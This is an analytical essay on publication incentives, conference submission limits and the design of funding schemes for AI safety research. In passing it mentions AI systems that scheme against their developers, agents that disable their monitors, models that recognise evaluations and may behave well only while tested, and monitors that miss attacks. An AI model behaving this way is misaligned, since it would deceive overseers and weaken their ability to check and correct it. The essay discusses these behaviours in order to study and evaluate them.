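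ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on language models, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. The penalty applied to the reviewers' own submissions regardless of the papers' quality.

Reviewers have also complained about AI use at ICLR 2027. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), by 机器之心, reports that one author posted a review that began with a chatbot's offer to provide one. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin raised the more serious objection that language models can find a hundred limitations in any paper but cannot tell which ones undermine its main claim. If he is right, authors may spend time on extra experiments that make no difference while a real error goes unnoticed.

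### Limits on submissions

For 2027, ICLR introduced a limit of 20 papers per author. It also allowed each author only one submission that had no author qualified to review. Qualifying generally requires earlier publications at major conferences. About 20 percent of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

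Judging by ICLR's own figures, these rules were unlikely to stop the growth. Hardly anyone had exceeded 20 papers. About 20 percent of 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted several. The one-paper rule could therefore have affected at most about 8 percent of all submissions that year, and it would have removed fewer than that because each author could keep one. The limits may have kept the 2027 total lower than it would otherwise have been, but they could not offset a threefold increase.

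A newcomer can also get around the one-paper rule by adding a qualified reviewer as an author. The chairs acknowledge that this gives established researchers a reason to sell or give away the use of their names as authors on work they did not do. Norway's bonus for foreign co-authors created a similar temptation, although that bonus went to the university, whereas adding a qualified reviewer helps the paper get reviewed at all.

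A stricter limit on submissions per author would make authors choose their best work, but it can also discard papers unnecessarily. Many conferences had limits in 2025, including AAAI and the computer vision conference CVPR, according to *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025). Suppose the limit is one paper each, and Ana and Ben submit a joint paper and then one paper each alone. If the conference goes through the submissions in order, it keeps the joint paper and rejects the other two. It could instead reject only the joint paper and keep two. Li and colleagues tested a method that looks for ways to reject fewer papers on 11 years of ICLR data, and it saved up to 19 percent of the papers that simpler rules would have rejected.

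When a conference limits the number of submissions per author, keeping as many papers as possible can still be unfair to some authors. For example, if it rejects a paper by a student and a professor because the professor has 25 submissions, the student may lose their only submission while the professor loses 4 percent of theirs. Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, therefore propose choosing which papers to reject according to how much each author would lose. Their method can efficiently minimize the average loss, but minimizing the worst-off author's loss is computationally much harder.

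ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* says the organizations behind the main language-processing conferences are considering limits for the first time. It calls the situation a "luxury problem" of a community that produces more than its reviewers can handle.

### Fees, penalties and refutations

A fee discourages weak papers more than strong ones. At $100 per submission, an author whose papers have a 25 percent chance of acceptance pays an average of $400 per accepted paper, while one whose papers have a 5 percent chance pays $2,000. IJCAI, another large AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for 2026 but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission. However, a well-funded laboratory can easily pay for speculative papers, while the same fee may deter a student at a poor university from submitting two good ones.

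The China Computer Federation had also lowered IJCAI in its ranking. Chinese researchers still did not submit fewer papers, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. This differs from the earlier evidence that authors abandon downgraded journals, but submissions to AI conferences were growing so fast that a moderate effect would be hard to see.

Conferences can also require authors to review papers in return for submitting their own. Under the ICLR 2027 rules, anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers, so the minimum is the same for an author with 20 submissions as for one with three. Requiring two reviews per submission would increase the obligation with every paper, although authors who resent the work may review badly.

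ICML's 2026 policy on thin slicing treats all of an author's submissions as prior work and requires papers on related topics to cite and discuss each other. If someone divides a study in half, the reviewers of each half can consider how much it adds to the other. ICML can reject all the papers of anyone who breaks this rule or submits low-quality AI-generated text. If ten papers each carry an independent 5 percent risk of being caught, the author has a 40 percent chance of losing all ten. Extra submissions therefore increase the author's risk, provided that the conference detects the abuse. ICML's submissions still doubled in the year it announced these rules, but nobody knows how many it would have received without them.

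In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. AI tools had made such papers easy to produce in large numbers. The rule shifts the checking to journals and conferences, which were already short of reviewers.

All these measures make publishing harder or more expensive. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes rewarding researchers who expose errors in published papers, who are rarely rewarded for it now. They would submit their critiques to reviewers chosen to judge such work, and an acceptance would count on their CVs like any other. However, the track could also encourage attacks on trivial mistakes in famous papers.

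NeurIPS has taken a smaller step. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that NeurIPS asked authors to choose a type of contribution for 2026, and that reviewers judge a paper's novelty by the standards of that type. The types allow for negative results, such as a promising method that turns out not to work. This addresses the assumption that most harmed research quality in Smaldino and McElreath's model, which was that journals published only positive findings. But accepting negative results does not necessarily mean accepting corrections to published papers, so someone who finds an error in an influential benchmark may still have to present the correction as a new discovery.

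## Whether the evidence carries over to AI safety research

The main funders of AI safety research choose among proposals, mostly by having experts in the field judge them, and usually pay before the research is done. They do not advertise a payment per paper, whereas Norway paid universities for what they had already published. Past papers can still affect who gets a grant, because the judges consider an applicant's previous work.

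### How the funders choose

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best-known philanthropic funder in the field. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million on 21 areas of technical research. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Staff asked the promising ones for a research plan and a budget, then decided on small grants after a short video call and on larger ones after more discussion. Applicants did not need a minimum number of publications, and staff encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. Staff admitted that their list favored areas the grant evaluators already knew, a bias that a publication count would not have.

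Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered grants of up to $5 million or more in its 2026 call. Its reviewers consider a proposal's fit with the research agenda, rigor, potential impact, feasibility and cost, as well as the team's expertise. A reviewer judging expertise will probably look at the team's papers, but the criteria don't favor a team with 40 papers over one with 10. The Alignment Project, a fund backed by the UK AI Security Institute and other governments, companies and philanthropies, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Researchers from any discipline can receive up to £1 million.

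The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, often to individuals. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000. The fund has now closed. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its outgoing managers say they relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work the fund supported, and less of it on grants.

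In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund also published nine lightly fictionalized cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Four were technical AI safety projects, and all four descriptions mention that the applicants had published in journals, major machine learning venues or other peer-reviewed outlets. The descriptions also mention software the applicants had built, tests they had contributed and models they had evaluated. The description of a community organizer in Southeast Asia mentions no papers. Publications seem to have served as one sign that an applicant could do the work, and an applicant who already had one good paper may have gained little from publishing more.

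Judging researchers without counting their papers can also favor the well-connected. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, says in *Grantmaking* that it can only consider researchers nominated by experts because it lacks the staff to evaluate more. A good researcher whom no expert has heard of therefore cannot apply, even if she has published many papers.

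### Publication records in a training program

MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, shows more clearly how publications affect careers. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that at the end of the program, more than 60 percent of participants called their publication record an obstacle to a career in the field. Mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 participants and thought 77 percent of those evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. They thought 41 percent could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company. The program evidently treats a conference paper as a mark of success, though neither of the mentors' estimates measures how many papers participants wrote.

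MATS also accepts other evidence of ability. In its advice to applicants, it lists blog posts and open-source projects alongside publications, and its website gives citation counts for former participants' work, including a forum post.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* is an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions from May 2026, hosted outside the program's website. It found that, in two recent cohorts, the score reviewers gave an applicant's publication record contributed more than any other to predicting who would publish after the program. Predictions based on all the application data separated later publishers from non-publishers moderately well. In a random pair of one publisher and one non-publisher, the publisher had the higher predicted score 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The cohorts were small, and the analysis tested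 its predictions on the same people it had used to make them, which exaggerates their accuracy.

It is much less clear that past papers predict good research. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the same analysis, compares the application data with mentors' ratings of participants' skill, execution, knowledge and commitment. The data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, and no single item predicted the ratings strongly in all three. The overview of the analysis recommends keeping the publication score because it is the "most consistent signal across cohorts", which is true for predicting later papers. The analysis therefore supports using the score to select people who will publish, but gives little reason to use it to select people whose results will be right.

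### An argument in five steps

The case that publication counts do particular harm in AI safety runs as follows:

1. Count-based rewards reach safety researchers.
2. Safety researchers respond to them.
3. Their response makes the research less rigorous.
4. A wrong safety result does more harm than a wrong result in other fields.
5. Counting papers is therefore worse in AI safety than elsewhere.

Direct evidence supports the first step, although it concerns employers more than funders. Schmidt Sciences gives grants to university teams, and Open Philanthropy offered to help new professors set up laboratories. A professor can win such a grant on the strength of her proposal and still work for a department that counts papers when it decides on tenure. Her students compete with other machine learning students for places and jobs. Researchers at nonprofits and companies are less exposed to paper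 counting. For example, an evaluator whose employer wants a reliable test gains little from splitting the results into several papers.

The second step rests mostly on analogy. Danish humanities scholars and Thai academics changed where they published, but nobody has compared safety researchers whose employers count papers with those whose employers do not. Some safety researchers may care less than other academics about their publication records. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people who expect human-level AI within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time. Newcomers competing for places have less freedom to neglect their publication records. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the program now admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

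The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer. He described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. He said this influenced which projects people took on, because they questioned putting time into a paper they expected the company to block. But this is one person's account, and it concerns whether a paper could be published at all, not how many papers someone had.

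Nobody has measured the third step in AI safety either. The best evidence comes from structural biologists who feared a rival and from British academics who rushed to meet an assessment deadline. Safety research does meet one of the conditions for expecting the same effect, because outsiders find it hard to see how careful a study was. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* argues that the field has no public benchmark people really believe in, so trusted experts have to think hard about a paper to judge it. In other areas of machine learning, a reader can at least check whether a method beat the previous record.

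Safety research can also lack rigor for reasons unrelated to publication counts. Transformer quotes researchers who compare recent studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with ape language studies from 50 years ago. They warn that a close-knit group of people worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behavior. If they are right, abolishing publication counts would not reduce this problem, but a skeptical outside reviewer might.

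The fourth step holds for some safety research but not for all of it. Under the earlier comparison of two careful studies with six quick ones, careful work was better once a wrong result did more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right one did good. Suppose that a mistaken decision to release a dangerous system costs 1,000 times what a right result is worth. The expected harm of a wrong result is then

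k = 1,000 × p

where p is the chance that the result leads to such a decision. Careful work is better if p is above about 1 in 1,200. A test that a company uses to decide on a release could easily exceed that, since even a 1 in 100 chance makes k equal to 10. A speculative paper about how a tiny neural network learns arithmetic almost certainly falls below it, and for papers like that the six quick studies may well be the better use of a year.

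Funders of early-stage work reason similarly. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing and a few great successes to make up for the rest. A funder with this approach can tolerate many wrong ideas, as long as nobody mistakes them for established results.

The harm a mistaken study does also depends on the kind of mistake. If a study wrongly finds that a model is dangerous, the developer may delay a useful product or spend money on unnecessary safeguards. If it wrongly finds that the model is safe, the developer may release it without safeguards it needs. The second mistake is usually worse and also harder to notice, because people have more reason to investigate a reported danger than to recheck a model that was found safe.

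Even if wrong safety results do ten times as much harm, the fifth step does not follow automatically. Suppose that counting papers raises the share of wrong results in chemistry from 10 to 15 percent. If it raises the share in AI safety from 10 to only 10.5 percent, the extra harm per study is the same in both fields. The conclusion therefore requires safety researchers to respond to publication counts about as strongly as other researchers do, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence. The argument is most convincing for university researchers who build tests that companies use, because they are evaluated by publication counts and others act on their results.

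### What reviewed venues could add

Rewarding reviewed publications could also make safety research more rigorous. The studies of biologists and British academics concern people who already sent their work to journals, but much safety research appears on company websites or on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where no editor arranges peer review. If a funder rewarded reviewed papers, some of these researchers would presumably submit their work to skeptical outside reviewers for the first time. Norway's and Italy's systems seemed to prompt those who had published least to publish more, and many safety researchers also have few reviewed publications.

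David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made the best-known case for academic venues in *Publish or Perish* (2023), a post on LessWrong. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, they typically answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger took the last answer as a sign of an incentive problem and suggested that funding might have to depend on producing work that outsiders can follow. He added, admitting that this was cynical, that not publishing protects researchers from competitors who might show that their work is wrong or out of date.

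Readers who agreed with him argued that people easily convince themselves they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly show that others had already done the work or that the reasoning has gaps. One who had written for both forums and peer-reviewed journals found that the journals required clearer thinking. Transformer reports a similar complaint from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods because they ignore the established venues.

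Outside readers may need a trustworthy signal of quality even more than researchers need criticism. *The role of academia in AI safety* concedes that academia is slow, credentialist and prone to publication races, but argues that the world relies on it to tell knowledge from quackery. A government official deciding whether to believe a warning about AI cannot assess the mathematics and may not know which forum authors other experts respect.

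Krueger's critics replied that writing for a conference takes time away from research. One of them, who had moved into AI safety full-time two years earlier, estimated that it would at least halve the useful work done by some people and projects. He also thought academics such as Krueger would bring good ideas into universities anyway. Another critic pointed out that thousands of researchers already have to publish to keep their funding, and asked what a dozen more would change.

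Part of this disagreement is about whose benefit to count. Suppose an author needs four weeks to turn a forum post into a paper, and the paper is worth one week of work to her career. She will leave the post as it is. But if the paper is clear and easy to find, and saves 20 outside researchers two working days each, it saves eight weeks in total and is worth writing. If only five people outside her circle would read it, it saves them two weeks in total, and she is right not to write it. A funder who pays for every reviewed paper encourages both the papers that save time overall and the ones that waste it.

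The value of review also depends on how many mistakes reviewers find. If 20 in 100 forum posts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 30 percent of them, sending all 100 to a conference exposes six errors. At four weeks of work per post, that is about 67 weeks for each error found. That much work would be reasonable for a test that companies rely on, but excessive for a speculative idea. The NeurIPS experiments also showed that reviewers at large conferences are inconsistent, and public comments on a forum sometimes find the same errors sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

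Rewarding conference papers could push safety researchers toward work that conferences accept. MacKinlay and Riedel's *An Alignment Journal* (2026) describes a planned journal for careful theoretical work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a popular benchmark. The editors plan to pay reviewers and name them. To tell readers more than that a paper was accepted, reviewers would also write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining its main contribution, its caveats and who should read it.

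MacKinlay and Riedel admit that their journal could fail by becoming a "status-chasing bottleneck". They also do not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, partly to keep the initial scope narrow. An author who wanted to show that an influential safety experiment does not replicate would need another venue, so a reward tied to this journal would not cover that work.

People disagree about how much safety work goes unreviewed. A reader who objected to Transformer's article claimed that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are usually doing work that academics find uninteresting. In the unsigned analysis, 37 of the 46 participants in one 2025 cohort had at least one publication, but the analysis does not separate reviewed papers from others. If the reader is right, an incentive to publish reviewed papers would mostly reward people for what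 they already do, and the work that remained unreviewed would mostly be on subjects that academics find uninteresting.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

The many weak benchmarks that conferences have accepted seriously challenge the idea that review improves safety research. The invented benchmark at the beginning, which was presented as a measure of safety but measured general ability, was based on a real pattern. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on several popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, rose closely with models' general capability. Scores on tests of whether a model resists users who try to trick it into giving harmful answers did not. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they had more of that knowledge.

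Those results concern models that are now far out of date, and developers have replaced many of the tests, but the problem extends beyond safety benchmarks from 2024. In a 2025 study of construct validity, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something vague, such as harmlessness or reasoning, but lacked a widely accepted definition of it. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. All 445 had passed peer review, so researchers could list each as a conference paper.

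A benchmark score is also weaker evidence of safety if models can recognize a test, because they might behave well only during it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study did not show that models behaved differently when they recognized a test.

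Checking a benchmark's validity, as the student in the invented example did, takes extra work. A researcher rewarded for each paper could spend that time on a second benchmark instead. Reviewers could counter this incentive by insisting on a validity study, but most conferences have not required one.

Schmidt Sciences warns in its 2026 call that proposals for benchmarks are uncompetitive without a credible argument for their validity. Besides construct validity, the argument could cover predictive validity (whether the score predicts how the model behaves after release) and robustness under optimization pressure (whether the score still means the same thing once developers train their models to raise it, which is where Goodhart's law would apply). A grantmaker can ask for this argument before any work begins, whereas a formula that counts papers applies only after they are published.

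### When finding nothing is the result

Safety researchers often hope for a null result. For example, an evaluator may test whether an AI agent tries to disable its monitor and report that it never did. Such results have a value in safety research that they lack in much of science, because a company may rely on one when it decides to release a system.

How much a null result means depends on how hard the researcher looked. If an agent behaves well in all of n independent trials, and its true rate of misbehavior is r, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is

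(1 − r)ⁿ

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that would produce such a record at least 5 percent of the time is about 3/n. By this standard, the true rate could be as high as 10 percent after 30 trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is the hardest part to establish.

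In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless labs do well because sloppy methods produce false discoveries, which journals prefer to publish. In safety testing, where finding no problem is good news, sloppy methods produce false reassurance. An evaluator who runs 30 easy trials, or whose poor instructions keep the agent from getting far enough to cause trouble, will probably find nothing and can write that up within a week. The result counts as one paper, just as a thorough study would. Making null results easier to publish should reduce false discoveries in other fields, but it could encourage weak safety tests unless reviewers check how hard the researchers tried to find a problem. Schmidt Sciences tries to address uninformative null results by asking applicants to explain what they would learn if their project failed.

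### Work that outsiders cannot fully see

Some of the safety research that most directly informs decisions takes place inside AI companies, on evidence the public cannot see. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that addressed catastrophic risk from models as capable as its Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on nonpublic evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the review anticipated.

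This work would have earned no points under Norway's rules, because METR published both reviews on its own website. A hiring committee that counted conference papers would not have counted it either. Yet if the review led Anthropic to correct its argument about a catastrophic risk, it was more useful than most conference papers. Outside reviewers could not have checked all of the work, because they did not have the evidence.

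The developers have since set terms for closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

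Suppose an evaluator working under these terms finds that a company's monitor misses 30 percent of the attacks she tries. The company repairs the monitor before release and redacts her method from the report, because attackers could use it against other systems. Her public report is two pages long and contains nothing a conference could review. If she had spent the same months attacking a freely downloadable model, she could have published every detail. If her next job depends on her publication record, the downloadable model is the better choice for her, even if hardly anyone uses it.

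A delay hurts a researcher less than a redaction does, since the delayed paper counts in full once it appears. But a delay can still matter to someone on a two-year contract, and it can make the finding less useful to everyone else if developers have replaced the model by then.

Secrecy also creates a problem that abandoning publication counts would not solve. If a company can redact the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports reduces that danger, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access. A second evaluator with the same access could check the redacted parts. That verification would be especially useful, but it would probably give the second evaluator even less to publish than the first.

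## Reward schemes for AI safety research compared

A funder can hire a second evaluator to check a redacted evaluation, but it cannot as easily influence how hundreds of researchers divide their time between writing and checking, because it sees only the writing. Under a flat rate per study, a hypothetical researcher who can finish either two careful studies or six quick ones in a year earns three times as much from the quick ones. On average, the six quick studies contain 2.4 wrong results in total and the two careful ones contain 0.2. A better scheme has to pay at least as much for the two careful studies as for the six quick ones.

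### Weighted counts and caps

A weighted count pays more for papers that pass a harder test, as Norway did with its level 2 journals. Suppose a paper earns w points in a selective venue and 1 point anywhere else. Let p be the chance that the selective venue accepts a careful paper, and q the chance that it accepts a quick one. The careful plan earns more only if

(w − 1)(p − 3q) > 2

If the venue accepts half of the careful papers and a tenth of the quick ones, the weight w must exceed 11 for careful work to earn more points. Norway's weight was 3. If the venue accepts a fifth of the quick papers, no weight is high enough, because six quick papers then earn the extra points more often than two careful ones. Weighting therefore favors careful work only if reviewers are more than three times as likely to accept it as quick work, and the NeurIPS experiments give little reason to expect that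 of a large machine learning conference.

Norway's output grew without a fall in citation impact, which is the best evidence for weights but is weak evidence about rigor. Authors can also seek out the easiest venue that earns the higher rate, as they seem to have done in Thailand. A safety funder could avoid this by basing the weight on the checks a study includes instead of its venue. For example, it could pay more for an evaluation if its authors showed that it detects a model trained to misbehave. If every careful study met that standard and no quick one did, any weight above 3 would be enough.

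Under a cap, the funder considers only two papers from each applicant, so there is no advantage in writing more. But a cap alone does not reward care. A researcher who works quickly can finish two papers in four months and spend the rest of the year on something else, while a careful one needs the whole year for the same credit. Careful work earns more credit only if reviewers can recognize it.

The cap also does not restrict papers that researchers publish but do not submit. If the researcher writes six quick papers anyway and later learns which ones were right, she has a 96 percent chance of having at least two right ones to submit. The others stay in circulation, where a company may rely on them. In Britain, limiting the number of submissions did not stop researchers from rushing out weaker papers before assessment deadlines.

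A safety funder could still adopt a cap easily. It could ask each applicant for two works, a page on how she checked them, and a list of any mistakes she or others have found since. An evaluator whose best work is confidential could submit the full report if the developer agreed to let the funder's reviewers read it.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researcher has any results. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan. A false positive then brings the researcher no more reward than a negative result, which removes most of the advantage that careless labs had in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

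Psychology provides some of the clearest evidence. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. In a study by Soderberg and colleagues (2021), 353 researchers reviewed registered reports alongside comparable papers and rated the registered reports higher on rigor. These ratings are closer to the quality that matters here than citations are, but they are based on opinions rather than repeated experiments.

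An evaluator can cheat by running the experiment before writing the plan. This is difficult in a clinical trial, but a language model can be tested in an afternoon for a few dollars. A developer could prevent this by giving the evaluator access to the model only after reviewers have approved the plan.

The format suits tests that a company will use to decide on a release, because these are the tests where evaluators most need protection from pressure to find a particular answer. The plan can set in advance the number of trials and the evidence the evaluator must provide to show that the test could have found a problem. The funder would pay in full for a well-executed test even if it found nothing. Review takes time and developers release models every few weeks, so a funder could approve one protocol and pay evaluators to apply it to each new model. This would work only until developers learned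 to train their models to pass the test.

### Payment for verification work

Suppose a funder audits a share a of the papers it has rewarded, finds every mistake in them, and takes back F papers' worth of credit for each wrong result. On average, the careful plan then earns 2 − 0.2aF and the quick plan 6 − 2.4aF. Care pays if

aF > 4/2.2 ≈ 1.8

With audits of 20 percent of papers, the penalty must therefore be about nine papers' credit.

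Such a penalty would be harsh on honest researchers. A careful researcher still gets one result in ten wrong, so each of her papers has a 2 percent chance of losing her the credit for nine. Over ten years and 20 papers, she has a 33 percent chance of being penalized at least once, and each penalty would erase four and a half years of credit. A funder would have to reserve the penalty for negligence, which is harder to establish than a wrong result.

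Paying a bonus for each paper that survives an audit wrongly favors quick studies over careful ones. Six quick studies produce 3.6 correct results on average and two careful ones produce only 1.8, so the quick researcher would collect twice as many bonuses.

Audits work much better with a cap of two papers. If the quick researcher submits two papers without knowing whether they are right, 0.8 of them will be wrong on average, compared with 0.2 for the careful researcher, so both bonuses and penalties now favor care. The quick researcher still saves eight months, but if she values that time at half a paper's credit, a penalty of only about four papers' credit is enough to offset it at a 20 percent audit rate.

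The audits need not cost much. If checking a paper takes a quarter of the money that producing it took, auditing 20 percent of papers adds 5 percent to the budget. The University of Bern's ERROR program, which began in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper and up to 2,500 more if they find serious errors. The program shows that a university can organize such payments, but it is too small to show whether it makes authors more careful.

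Paying reviewers for each error they find encourages them to report trivial ones, so the bonus should depend on how much the error changes the conclusion. A reviewer paid a flat fee can collect it after a brief look. A funder could guard against that by planting a few known errors in the material and checking how many the reviewer finds.

In AI safety, the funder should audit the evaluations that companies cite when they release a model, and the benchmarks that many developers use, more often than random selection would. A mistake in this work affects more decisions than one in an obscure paper.

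### Long grants and prizes

A long grant funds a researcher instead of a project and pays the same whether she completes two studies or six. This is close to the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when an employer cannot measure an essential part of the job.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supported selected scientists for five years, judged them leniently at their first review, and phased out their funding if it did not renew them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder, mostly paid for defined projects over shorter periods. The study compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

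HHMI funding increased publications by an estimated 39 percent and papers in the top percentile of citations by 96 percent. The scientists it funded also produced more papers that attracted less attention than anything they had written before, as expected of people who take risks.

The comparison has weaknesses. HHMI chose people it expected to do unusually well, and statistical adjustment may not remove that advantage. It also gave them generous funding and prestige, so the freedom to fail may explain only part of the difference. The outcomes are publications and citations, so the study is evidence more about influential work than careful work.

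Applicants can game long grants mainly during selection, by currying favor with the people who choose the recipients. A safety funder would also hesitate to commit to five years of funding in a field that changes every few months. It could offer three years of funding and a fourth year to wind down, and let the researcher change topics without asking permission. At the final review, it could ask what she had learned and which earlier claims she no longer believed.

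Prizes let funders wait until they know more before deciding what to reward. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited ideas for getting an AI system to report what it knows. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them. This shows that modest prizes can attract many entries on a difficult safety problem. But the judges assessed the ideas within weeks, before anyone could know whether they would be useful.

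A funder could award prizes for usefulness two years after a set of studies appeared. It could ask engineers and officials which studies had changed a decision, pay someone to check whether those results had held up, and reward the studies whose results had. But researchers who need money for rent and computing cannot wait two years for it. At the hospital in Rome, a bonus after publication brought no increase in papers from doctors who had no research funding, so prizes probably work best as an addition to grants. Paying everyone whose work met the standard, instead of only the first to finish, would avoid the races that seem to have harmed quality in structural biology.

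### Expert panels and lotteries

All these schemes depend on a funder's judgment about which people to choose, which plans to approve or which errors are serious. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) found that NIH panels' scores helped predict citations. Among more than 130,000 funded projects, those with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations on average. But in a smaller experiment, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. All 25 had won funding, so the reviewers were choosing among good proposals, which is the task panels do least well.

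*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured the same thing for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

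Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. A stricter calculation, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83 percent.

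In the recorded discussions, 23 percent of the researchers' disagreements came from misreadings and confusing text, and more time would presumably resolve most of those. Another 23 percent came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. A further 21 percent arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More reading would not settle this last group, but a funder could settle it by deciding which of the three criteria matters most to it.

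A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. With four researchers, that is 40 minutes of expert time per proposal, or $100 at $150 an hour. If ten people apply for each grant, judging them costs $1,000 per grant, which is small even compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of $42,000. Ten times as much reading would cost $10,000, about 2 percent of an average Alignment Project grant but nearly a quarter of an average Long-Term Future Fund grant. A shortage of qualified people with weeks to spare is probably a bigger obstacle than their fees.

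The experts' agreement does not prove them right. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research, and ten researchers from two organizations may overlook the same problems.

Reviewers often disagree when they compare ordinary proposals, which is a good argument for a partial lottery. The panel funds the few proposals that everyone admires, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots for the rest. This saves reviewers the time they would spend ranking proposals they cannot reliably tell apart, and it gives less-connected applicants a fair chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some of its grants since 2013. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants, 63 percent of those who responded found a lottery acceptable for exploratory research. Their approval does not show that lotteries lead to better research, and winning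 a lottery does not make researchers more careful.

Applicants can game a grant lottery by entering more than once. If a third of the entries win, someone with three entries has about a 70 percent chance of at least one grant. A safety funder would need to limit each person to one entry and set the minimum standard high enough to keep out AI-written proposals with no serious researcher behind them.

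### Whether AI systems can do the judging

AI reviewers would make judging proposals much cheaper if they were good at it. On the 92 pairs, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time. The other models' agreement with the experts was indistinguishable from chance, including that of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Being good at other work therefore did not make a model a good judge of proposals.

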